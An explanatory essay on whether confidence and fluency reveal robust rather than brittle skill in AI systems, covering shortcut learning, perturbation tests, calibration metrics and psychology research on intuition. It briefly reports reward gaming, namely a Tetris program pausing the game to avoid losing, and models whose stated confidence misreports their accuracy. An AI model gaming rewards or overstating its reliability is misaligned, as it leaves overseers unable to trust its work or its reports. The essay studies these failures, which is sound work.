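# Do fluency and confidence show that an AI system has learned a skill soundly?

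## Robust skills, brittle skills and the signals that might tell them apart

People who have mastered a skill usually perform it with ease and confidence, and others take these as signs of mastery. AI systems show similar signs that engineers can measure, such as a language model's stated confidence in an answer or the smoothness of a robot arm's movements. Machine-learning researchers have also documented many systems that perform well and then fail after a change that should not have mattered. Experiments can test whether the measurable signs warn of such failures.

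### Two classifiers with the same score

Two hypothetical image classifiers, programs that assign labels to pictures, sort pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. The pictures come from Waterbirds, a dataset that goes back to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) and that researchers made by pasting cut-out birds onto scenes of water or land. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Classifier A relies on the bird and labels 95% of the pictures correctly. Classifier B ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" when it is land. B labels 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures correctly, which is also 95%.

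Now give every bird a background at random. A still scores 95%, and B drops to 50%, the level of a coin toss.

A and B are idealised, and real networks fall between them. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier of modest size, on two versions of the bird pictures. In the first, the backgrounds were random with respect to the bird's class. In the second, they matched the class in at least 127 pictures out of 128. On test pictures with random backgrounds, the network trained on the first version misclassified 2.1% and the one trained on the second misclassified 18.2%. A network that used only the background would have misclassified about half, so the second network had also learned something about birds. When the backgrounds were forced to match in 15 of every 16 training pictures, the error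 rate was 8.5%.

Classifier A has *learned competence*, an ability acquired in training that produces correct results for reasons that hold beyond the training examples. It also has a *robust skill*, meaning that its success rate holds up when features irrelevant to the task change. Classifier B has a *brittle skill*, which succeeds in familiar conditions but fails after changes that leave the task essentially the same. B relies on a *shortcut*, a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but is not what makes it right. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system trained on and the data it now meets. A *perturbation test* changes irrelevant features of a task to see whether the system still succeeds. Robustness is a success rate over the changes testers thought to make, while competence depends on the reasons for success, which nobody observes directly. A good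 result on a perturbation test is therefore evidence of competence, and stronger evidence when the changes are more varied.

Not all researchers define shortcuts this way. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three definitions in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails under distribution shift, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that adversarial changes to the input can easily overturn. They add their own measure, which the bird pictures can illustrate. When two pictures show the same class of bird against different backgrounds, a classifier that gives two different answers scores −1. When they show different classes of bird against the same background, a classifier that gives the same answer twice scores +1. Correct answers score 0 on either kind of pair. The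 shortcut bias is the same-background average minus the same-bird average, divided by two, so brittleness on this measure is a matter of degree. The bias is 1 for B and 0 for a classifier that always goes by the bird. Li and colleagues prove that, where a fully correct feature exists, any classifier that is right only some of the time has some shortcut relative to that feature.

A perturbation test is also only as good as the judgement of what counts as irrelevant. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". Surroundings help in ordinary photographs, and Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found that removing the natural scene around an object lowered image classifiers' accuracy by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. A system for finding birds in the wild might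 reasonably use water as a cue, and a test with random backgrounds would then penalise it for something its owner wanted.

### Why the ordinary score cannot separate them

The usual measure of a skill is the success rate on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. Geirhos and colleagues show the limits of this measure with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, moons at the top left or bottom right, and moons were smaller than stars. The network could therefore solve the problem by shape, by position or by counting white pixels. Testing it on new pictures made the same way cannot show which rule it learned, because all three give the right answer. When the experimenters controlled for position, the network's accuracy fell to that of random guessing, which showed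 that it had used position.

Bigger data sets and standard training do not ensure that a model learns the sound rule. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Their ordinary scores were almost the same, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. Chance in training had produced networks that performed almost equally well on the ordinary test but differed under stress. The size of the effect depends on how the photographs are changed. With altered brightness, the standard deviation was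 only 0.3 points. Language models showed a similar pattern. Among 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation between the models' handling of gendered pronouns and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

A network that scores better on familiar data can be the more brittle one. Tsoy and Konstantinov stamped a small digit in the corner of everyday pictures, so that the digit nearly always indicated the label. On pictures that all carried the digit matching their label, the network trained this way made errors on 0.3%, against 4.2% for a network trained with random digits. When the digits were random, the error rates were 25.3% and 4.3% respectively.

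The ordinary score still carries some information. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that more accurate models tend to depend less on backgrounds. For 30 versions of a larger network, D'Amour and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.47 between the ordinary score and accuracy on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. (A rank correlation of 0 means no relation between two orderings, and 1 means the same ordering.) For the 50 smaller networks it was 0.22, with an interval that included zero. Those networks had nearly equal ordinary scores, so there was little variation to correlate with ObjectNet accuracy.

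### Why evaluators want a cheaper sign

Perturbation tests are the obvious way to tell a robust skill from a brittle one, and D'Amour and colleagues describe three forms. In the bird example, an evaluator could use the existing test set to compare accuracy on landbirds against land and water backgrounds, build a new test set with different backgrounds, or move the same bird from scene to scene and check whether the answer changes. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recommends such comparisons for detecting shortcuts. A fall in accuracy suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, since some perturbations, such as heavy pixelation, also destroy information that a sound classifier needs.

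These tests work when the evaluator knows what to vary. Roder and Schweighofer trained a classifier only on Waterbirds pictures in which the bird matched its background, and it got 68.4% right on a test set that included mismatched ones. When they cut out the birds and swapped the backgrounds during training, accuracy rose to 95.1%. The fix took little work, with rough labels needed on only 287 pictures, because the shortcut in Waterbirds is well known. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector with a shortcut that few people would have thought to test for in advance. The detector did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

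The number of conditions is a further obstacle. Bersch and colleagues cut objects out of photographs and pasted them into 1,137 background scenes, which gives about 14 million possible combinations even without varying the lighting or camera angle. They tested 35 models on a sample of these combinations. Every model became less accurate as the background became less related to the object, with accuracy falling by roughly 9 to 19 points from the best-matched pairs to the worst. Roder and Schweighofer add that real examples which break a misleading link can be prohibitively expensive to collect or physically hard to obtain.

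Large general-purpose models still have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer tested three of them on the bird pictures without training them on the task. CLIP, which matches images with text, got 60.0% right, and SAM 3, which finds and outlines objects, got 64.1%. Qwen3-VL, which takes images and writes text, reached 86.5% when instructed to ignore the background, and did significantly worse without that instruction. But on pictures of dogs in varied scenes, CLIP got at least 91.9% right in every variant. Success on one set of perturbations does not guarantee success on another, so an evaluator with a limited budget who doesn't know which shortcuts a model might use would benefit from a sign in the model's ordinary output that can be read without extra tests.

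### How the systems produce such signs

A classifying network computes a score for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities with a fixed formula, the softmax. For two labels with scores a and b, the probability of the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where e is about 2.718. Scores of 4 and 1 give about 95% and 5%. The formula uses only the scores, so a 4 that comes from water behind the bird gives the same 95% as a 4 that comes from webbed feet. The probabilities must also add up to 100%, so a bird classifier splits the 100% between waterbird and landbird even when the picture shows a teapot.

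Language models apply the same formula to text. The labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the *token probability* is the probability the model assigns to a token coming next. The program picks a token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of the random draw, the same question can get different answers on different runs. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Long answers get low probabilities just because they have more tokens, so evaluators often average over the tokens or look only at the one that determines the answer, such as the letter in a multiple-choice test.

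Many current models write a long text, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer. Each token in the trace becomes part of the input for the next, so the trace can change the answer. But the trace is still output, and nothing about how the model produces it guarantees that it accurately records the computation behind the answer.

One of the two broad kinds of training is learning from examples, in which each input comes with its right answer and the procedure adjusts the network to make that answer more probable. Language models start this way, with the next token of existing text as the answer. Robots can also learn this way, by imitating recordings of an expert, and they can learn shortcuts too. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022) describes controllers that had lower error on the expert's data but failed catastrophically when they ran on a robot or car. Which cue a network learns to use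 depends partly on how easy each cue is to extract. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), bird classifiers favoured the background when the birds in the training pictures were small and the bird when they were large.

In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries something and receives a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Nobody supplies the right answer, but the designer has to define what earns a reward, which makes a different sort of shortcut possible. Geirhos and colleagues cite a Tetris program that learned to pause the game so that it would never lose. Developers now use both kinds of training on the same language model, usually examples first and rewards afterwards.

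Evaluators can then measure six signs of apparent mastery.

| Signal | How evaluators measure it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how probable it is that its answer is right, in words or numbers | The reply |
| Token probability | Read off the probabilities of the tokens in the answer | Access to the model's probabilities |
| Low effort | Count the tokens in the reasoning trace, or find how early in the trace or the network's layers high confidence in the final answer appears (early commitment) | The trace, or the network's internals |
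| Consistency | Run the same task again or reword it, and count how often the result agrees | Several runs |
| Smooth movement | Compute jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, along the path | A record of the movement |
| Fluent wording | Have readers rate the text, or compute how probable it is under a language model | The text |

Stated confidence is easy to confuse with token probability. When a model writes "I am 90% sure", it generates that figure as text, and the figure need not match the probabilities from which the model drew its answer.

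### What would make a signal informative

A signal is informative about soundness if it predicts the result of a perturbation test better than the ordinary score does. An evaluator can check this by recording the signal for a group of systems on familiar data, running the perturbation test, and seeing whether the signal predicts which systems hold up better. The 50 ImageNet networks would suit this check because their ordinary scores hardly differ, so any real prediction would have to come from something else. Where scores do differ, the signal has to improve on the prediction made from scores alone. The same check works within a single model if the evaluator compares problems instead of networks. Among the problems the model solves, the signal should predict which ones it will still solve after an irrelevant change.

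Most research on confidence concerns predicting whether a single answer is right, which is different from telling whether a skill is robust. Suppose classifiers A and B each attach 95% confidence to every picture, and both are right 95% of the time on familiar data. Both are then perfectly calibrated on that data, meaning that their confidence matches their success rate. An evaluator can use this to judge how far to trust the next answer on familiar data, but not to predict which classifier will fail on new backgrounds.

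D'Amour and colleagues found a real example of this in a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They compared two copies of the system that differed only in the random seed used in the last stage of training. The two had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data, but their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type that was not in that data.

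## The argument from skilled people, premise by premise

Observers trust a pianist who plays without strain, or a doctor who answers without hesitation, because these signs usually accompany skill. The inference from such signs to sound learning rests on three premises:

1. Sound learning makes performance easy, smooth and confident.
2. Unsound learning produces the same signs much less often.
3. The observer reads the signs in the conditions where the learning took place.

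The argument needs the third premise because a sign of skill at one task can be uninformative at another. A chess master's quick move is evidence of skill at chess, but the same person's quick bet on a share price may involve no skill.

### How much a signal can raise the odds

We can measure the strength of this inference with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. After an evaluator sees the signal, the odds that a system is robust equal the earlier odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the share of robust systems that show the signal divided by the share of brittle systems that show it.

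In a hypothetical group of 100 robust systems and 100 brittle ones, the odds of robustness start out even. All the systems have the same ordinary score, so we can measure what the signal adds to the score. If 90 of the robust systems and 30 of the brittle ones show the signal, the likelihood ratio is 3, and the signal raises the probability of robustness from 50% to 75% (90 of the 120 systems that show it). If 80 of the brittle systems show it instead, the ratio drops to 1.125 and the probability rises only to 53% (90 of 170). The absence of the signal would then be better evidence than its presence, since 20 of the 30 systems without it are brittle.

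Robust systems are fluent and confident at the same rate in both cases, so observing experts, however many, cannot establish that fluency and confidence indicate a sound skill. That also requires counting how often learners without a sound skill look just as assured.

The probability that a system is robust also depends on the starting odds. If only one system in five is robust, a signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the probability from 20% to 43%, so a system that shows the signal is still more likely to be brittle. Several signals can give stronger evidence than one, but only if each adds new information. Starting from even odds, two independent signals with a ratio of 3 each would raise the probability to 90%. If the second repeats the first, the probability stays at the 75% that one signal gives.

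### Where ease is good evidence

Psychologists have good evidence that sound learning can make performance easy. Kahneman, who had studied errors of intuitive judgement, and Klein, who had studied the successes of experts, review much of it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). By one estimate, chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which lets them find a good move without working through the alternatives. Fire commanders usually thought of just one option, imagined carrying it out and acted on it if it seemed to work, although Klein and his collaborators had expected them to compare two. Nurses in a unit for newborn babies could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Interviewers later identified the cues the nurses used, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

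Kahneman and Klein adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's explanation that intuition of this sort is simply recognition. A cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned, and that supplies the answer. The expert need not be aware of the cue.

The philosopher Peter Railton defends intuition on similar grounds. Psychologists and experimental philosophers had traced moral intuitions to fast, automatic emotional responses, which cast doubt on their authority. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) cites neuroscience research suggesting that the system behind these responses learns flexibly. On this view, the system builds a picture of what is good or bad about a situation, revises it with experience, and uses it to guide decisions. A spontaneous judgement could then draw on a good deal of experience that the person cannot put into words.

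*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, grants that intuitions come from surprisingly sophisticated learning but denies that philosophers may therefore use them in arguments without giving reasons to trust them. The objection seems right, and it applies beyond moral philosophy. A capable learning system will also pick up a misleading pattern if its experience contains one, and nothing in Railton's account implies that the resulting judgement would come less easily. His account supports the premise that sound learning produces ready answers, but it doesn't establish how often unsound learning produces them too.

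Intuitive feelings carry some information. *Intuitive decisions on the fringes of consciousness* (Price and Norman, 2008) describes experiments in which people judged whether they had seen a string of letters before. Their feeling of knowing was right more often than chance, even when they could not remember seeing the string. But experimenters could strengthen the same feeling for a string nobody had seen, just by making its spelling more regular.

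The most careful defence of ease as evidence concerns belief in statements. People are more inclined to believe a statement they have met before, or one in print that stands out clearly from its background, and psychologists attribute both effects to *processing fluency*, the felt ease of taking something in. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, ask when this is a good reason for belief. They start from Bayes' theorem:

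P(true | easy) = P(easy | true) × P(true) / [P(easy | true) × P(true) + P(easy | false) × P(false)]

They consider only statements that a person has already encountered, and they assume that repetition makes false statements as easy to process as true ones. P(easy | true) then equals P(easy), so P(true | easy) equals P(true). If 90% of the statements a person has encountered are true, 90% of the easy ones are also true. Believing the easy ones is reasonable as long as more than half of the statements the person has encountered are true.

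However, the likelihood ratio in this calculation is 1, so ease adds nothing. The 90% comes entirely from the assumption that most statements people meet are true. An evaluator who knew that 90% of systems were robust could likewise trust a confident system, but no more than a hesitant one.

A reviewer of the paper proposed a different calculation, which Reber and Unkelbach report in a footnote. It covers all possible statements, including those the person has never met. Suppose one in a thousand statements is true, and that a third of the true ones are easy but only one in a thousand of the false ones is. The likelihood ratio is then about 333, which makes ease very strong evidence. It raises the probability of truth from 0.1% to about 25%, but that still leaves about three in four easy statements false. The two calculations give opposite results because they start from different populations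 of statements.

Later experiments are relevant to the assumption that true and false statements are equally easy to read. *Truth feels easy* reports five experiments with 712 participants, in which people found true statements easier to read than false ones only when they knew which were true. Ease depended on what readers already believed, so it could not help them judge statements whose truth they did not know.

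What people take ease to mean also depends on experience. Reber and Unkelbach describe a study in which Unkelbach showed people statements they could check against what they knew, such as that a day has 24 hours. For one group, all the statements in easily readable colours were false and all the hard-to-read ones were true. When this group then judged unfamiliar statements, they took difficulty as a sign of truth, even when the ease came from repetition instead of colour. This supports the premise about conditions, since ease can indicate truth in one environment and falsehood in another.

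### Confidence without skill

After reviewing the successes of experts, Kahneman and Klein conclude that trust in an intuitive judgement should depend on two conditions. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are observable things with a stable relation to what happens next. Second, the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Firefighting meets the first condition fairly well, but picking individual shares does not, because a share's price already reflects any public information that would predict it. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where a skilled player's bets succeed more often, though not every time.

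Regularity can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term *wicked environment* for settings in which people are likely to develop wrong intuitions. Hogarth's example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease he had predicted. He had good reason to feel sure, because he had extensive experience and consistent feedback.

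Kahneman and Klein deny that people can tell from the inside whether a judgement comes from skill, because "no subjective marker" separates correct intuitions from those that a crude rule of thumb produces. In one of their examples, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. About half the students at the most selective American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could foresee how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate.

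These examples count against the premise that unsound learning rarely produces the signs of mastery. They don't show how often unsound learning produces those signs, because Kahneman and Klein chose them as illustrations and did not sample people's judgements in general. Both think that most everyday intuitions are skilled and successful. They also note that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback and bear the consequences of error, tend to know the limits of their expertise.

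Those limits can be narrow. Auditors may be expert with figures such as the money owed to a firm but much weaker at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule. Kahneman sees it as one source of overconfidence, because professionals whose confidence in one task is supported by feedback can be overconfident in a neighbouring one. An observer who sees them at the neighbouring task is then seeing confidence that they learned on a different task.

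A theory from the psychologist Asher Koriat explains how confidence can be informative in general and still mislead on particular questions. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that a person choosing between two answers draws a small sample of considerations from memory, perhaps seven, each favouring one answer. The person picks the answer that most of them favour and feels more confident the more the considerations agree.

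Suppose that 70% of the considerations a person could draw favour answer X, and that the person draws seven. A majority will then favour X about 87% of the time. Six or seven will favour X 33% of the time, and the other answer only 0.4% of the time. High confidence therefore goes almost entirely to X, whether or not X is correct.

The model predicts that confidence will track the popular answer, whether it is right or wrong. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, had already found this pattern with general-knowledge questions. On questions that most people got right, the correlation between a person's confidence and the correctness of the answer averaged +0.47, on a scale from −1 to 1. On questions that most people got wrong, it averaged −0.24, so people were more confident when they were mistaken. Wrong answers also came faster than right ones on these questions. Confidence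 did predict whether people would give the same answer again. The 40 participants whose repeat answers Koriat analysed gave the same answer 95% of the time when their confidence had been above their own median and 74% of the time when it had been below. Koriat (2024) concludes more generally that confidence reflects how reliably a person would make the same choice, and accuracy only indirectly.

Koriat deliberately included many deceptive questions, so the negative correlation does not mean that confidence usually misleads. In everyday matters, the considerations people draw on mostly point to the truth, so a confident answer is more likely to be right. On deceptive questions, the likelihood ratio falls below 1, and confidence is evidence against the answer. People cannot tell from how confident they feel which kind of question they are answering.

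His results also limit what an observer gains by combining signs. In the model, a fast answer, a confident answer and an answer the person would give again all reflect agreement among the same considerations, so seeing all three is much weaker evidence than three independent signs would be.

### Easy practice and lasting skill

Koriat's questions test knowledge that people already have. Research on training is more relevant to telling a robust skill from a brittle one, because it compares how well learners do during practice with how well they do later. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines learning as a relatively permanent change that supports retention and transfer to new situations, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or just after it. It reviews many experiments in which performance did not match learning.

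In a classic experiment from 1979, participants learned three arm movements, each of which knocked over small wooden barriers in a set order. One group practised each movement 18 times in a row, and the other practised each the same number of times but in a mixed order. The first group was faster throughout practice. After ten minutes, and again after ten days, the mixed-practice group performed better overall, and it also did better on a movement that neither group had practised. In another experiment, children threw beanbags at a target on the floor. Some always threw from 3 feet, and others from 2 and 4 feet. When everyone threw from 3 feet in a later test, the children who had never practised at that distance were more accurate.

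Learners do not notice the difference. In a study of painting styles, participants saw some artists' works grouped by artist and other artists' works mixed together. They were better at recognising new paintings by the artists they had seen mixed, yet most said afterwards that grouping had helped them more. Bjork (1999) warns that learners can be "fooled by their own performance" in this way.

In another experiment described in Soderstrom and Bjork's review, participants answered easy general-knowledge questions and predicted which answers they would later recall having given. They expected to remember the answers that had come fastest, but in the later test they recalled the slow ones more often.

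Some of this evidence concerns forgetting, which matters less for a network whose weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed afterwards. The experiments on transfer are closer to perturbation tests. They show that a way of training can improve performance during practice but produce a skill that adapts less well. This can also happen to networks, as it did to the one trained on pictures with a telltale digit. A learner's ease during practice may therefore reflect how narrow the practice was.

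### Which premises carry over to trained networks

Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by the environment it came from and the person's history of learning there, rather than by how confident the person feels. Evaluators can follow this advice more closely with a network than with a person if they have the training data. They can count how often a suspected cue accompanies each answer in that data, which nobody could do for a nurse's years on a ward.

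Evaluators who check the environment also have to ask whether a cue will stay valid where the system will work, since the background is a highly valid cue within the Waterbirds training set. Kahneman and Klein similarly say that an algorithm should replace human judgement only if changing conditions are unlikely to make it obsolete, and that people should keep watching for relevant changes. They were thinking mainly of statistical formulas that combine a known list of variables, whereas nobody draws up such a list for a large network.

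Feedback is easier to check in supervised learning than in reinforcement learning. A network that learns from labelled examples gets immediate feedback on every answer, and the main worry is whether the labels are correct. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is only as good as the reward. If a system can earn the reward without doing the task, its training resembles a wicked environment, in which more practice strengthens the wrong habit.

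The premise about sound learning applies best to networks of the three. Training on examples raises the probability that a network assigns to the right answer, so a network with a sound skill should give confident answers on familiar data. But training also makes a network confident when it relies on a shortcut that nearly always works, which undermines the premise that unsound learning rarely produces the signal. We cannot tell from the human studies how often this happens in networks.

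Evaluators choose the test data, so they can easily satisfy the premise about conditions by using familiar data. But shortcuts work on familiar data, so nothing in such a test would lower a brittle network's confidence.

People's ease with a skill comes largely from practice, but developers can train some of a network's signals directly, for instance by rewarding a language model for answers that sound sure. If such training leads 90% of brittle systems to show a signal that 90% of robust systems already showed, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and evaluators can no longer use the signal to judge robustness.

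## Confidence that matches accuracy

When a model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate, a user can estimate how many mistakes to expect. To tell which answers are likely to be mistakes, the user also needs discrimination, meaning that the model's confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A system can have either property without the other.

### Measuring calibration and discrimination

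The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts a model's answers into groups with similar confidence, often ten groups that each span ten percentage points, and compares the average confidence in each group with the success rate. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here N is the number of answers and n_m is the number in group m. The ECE does not show the direction of the gap, so evaluators often also report *overconfidence*, which is average confidence minus overall accuracy.

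The *Brier score* needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the confidence c in an answer and the outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Lower is better, and a model that claims 50% every time gets 0.25.

AUROC measures discrimination. The evaluator takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and counts how often the right one has the higher confidence:

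AUROC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. Model C's stated confidence is always 80%. Model D's is 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.160 |
| Model D | 0.188 | 1 | 0.162 |

C is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0, because its confidence equals its success rate. But it cannot discriminate between right and wrong answers. It gives both answers the same confidence in all 1,600 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so its AUROC is at chance. D discriminates perfectly, giving the right answer higher confidence in every pair, but it is badly calibrated. Its ECE is 0.8 × |1 − 0.99| + 0.2 × |0 − 0.90| = 0.188, and nearly all of that comes from its 90% confidence in answers that are always wrong. If the evaluator groups the 90%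 and 99% answers together, D's ECE is 0.172.

The Brier scores are almost the same because this measure combines the two properties. When confidence takes only a few values, the score exactly equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating answers with different success rates, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. For C this is 0 − 0 + 0.16 = 0.16, and for D it is 0.162 − 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.162.

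D's confidence scores are much easier to correct than C's. Anyone with a record of D's past answers could replace its 99% with 100% and its 90% with 0%, which would make D perfect on all three measures. Relabelling doesn't help C, because C gives every answer the same number. A model can reach an ECE of 0 by giving its average success rate as its confidence in every answer, so a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a model can recognise its mistakes.

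### Eleven models on six kinds of question

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 language models to answer questions and state the probability that each answer was right. The six question sets covered true-or-false trivia, science trivia, logic puzzles from a law-school admission test, reading comprehension, checking ready-made answers (about half of them false) and estimating how long a person will live. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. Answers with higher confidence were still more often right.

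The overall gap of 9 points doesn't show that models were overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others. Claude Sonnet 3.7 got 42% of the logic puzzles right, but its stated confidence was 81%. OpenAI's o3 got 98% of the reading questions right, but its stated confidence was only 76%. Its ECE was 0.22 on the reading questions and 0.04 on the trivia, where it made far more mistakes.

The life-expectancy test, which Michael and colleagues call LifeEval, gives a more precise check. Normally an evaluator sees only whether an answer was right, which says little about whether 30% was a sensible figure for that answer. In LifeEval the true probability is known. A model learns a person's sex and the age the person has already reached, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official American life tables then supply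 the actual probability for a guess of k years and a margin of r:

P = Σ S_i × q_i, for every age i from k − r to k + r

S_i is the chance that the person lives to age i, and q_i is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. If a model predicts death at 78 with a margin of five years, the formula adds the chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83.

With a margin of one year, only three ages count as correct. The models' average confidence on these questions was 34.2%, but their accuracy was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and their accuracy was 92.0%.

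Five of the models were reasoning models, trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering, and the other six were ordinary chat models. On LifeEval, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 and the chat models 0.150, although the two groups' guesses were about equally good. The correlation between stated and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models.

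Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of those from o3. But memorisation does not seem to explain the whole gap between reasoning and chat models. The two Claude reasoning models showed almost no such signs, and their ECEs of 0.040 and 0.063 were lower than any chat model's. When Michael and colleagues kept only the answers without signs of memorised figures, the average ECE was 0.044 for reasoning models and 0.133 for chat models, though this left fewer than 50 answers for each of three reasoning models.

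The advantage also depends on the task. On the science trivia, the two groups had nearly the same average ECE, between 0.06 and 0.07. The LifeEval figures therefore do not show that reasoning models are better calibrated in general.

### Why hard questions produce overconfidence

Psychologists have long found that people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the *hard-easy effect*. The simplest explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an imperfect measure to fall nearer the average than the thing it measures. If confidence responds only partly to difficulty, it will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high.

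Suppose a model is right 70% of the time overall, and its confidence moves only half as far from 70% as its accuracy does. On a hard test where it gets 30% right, its average confidence will be 50%. On an easy test where it gets 90% right, its average confidence will be 80%. The model is not overconfident overall, but an evaluator who gave it only the hard test would find it 20 points overconfident.

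The LifeEval figures fit this account fairly well. Between the smallest margin and the largest, true probability rose by 82 points and stated confidence by 46, a little over half as much. The test is also good evidence that the effect is real, because the life tables fix the difficulty of each question in advance. If an evaluator instead labels questions "hard" because a model got them wrong, any model will appear overconfident on them.

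Models differ greatly in how much their confidence responds to difficulty. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grew as questions became harder, on a scale where 0 means that confidence keeps pace with difficulty and 1 means that it doesn't respond at all. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.05, while Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and was about the same whether its margin was one year or 20.

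Regression to the mean doesn't explain why confidence responds so weakly to difficulty. Michael and colleagues suggest that a model, like a person, may lack relevant knowledge without any sign that it is missing. Whatever the cause, measured overconfidence depends on both the model and the test. The same test is harder for a weaker model, so that model will tend to look more overconfident than a stronger one, even if their confidence responds to difficulty in the same way.

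### Calibration of frontier models

The best-known calibration figures for recent models come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that Scale AI, a data company, compiled with the Center for AI Safety. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports each model's accuracy and a calibration error based on its stated confidence. This is a root-mean-square error, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, averages them, and takes the square root. Large gaps count for more, so the result is never smaller than the ECE for the same groups.

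When the exam first came out, models got less than 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. The top model on the leaderboard has since reached 54.8% accuracy with an error of 39. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's results for several models as of May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 46.4% right with an error of 51, GPT-5.4 Pro got 44.3% with an error of 38, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 36.2% with an error of 47. A model that got 46% right and claimed 97% confidence on every question would have an error of 51.

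Part of the improvement since the launch is expected from the hard-easy effect, since models now get more of the questions right. But models with similar accuracy can still differ in calibration. The second-ranked model on the leaderboard got 46.5% right, almost exactly as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and had a calibration error of only 20. Evaluators do not always report calibration for the newest systems. For example, Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 46.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 but does not give its calibration error.

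The exam probably exaggerates how overconfident these models are in ordinary use. Its organisers accepted a question for human review only if several leading models of the time failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did no better than chance. This process collects questions on which models are confidently wrong, much as Koriat's deceptive questions did for people. Mistakes in the answer key also inflate the measured overconfidence, since they count confident correct answers as errors. Scale Labs expects these mistakes to limit scores on the original set and now points to a version that its partner keeps correcting.

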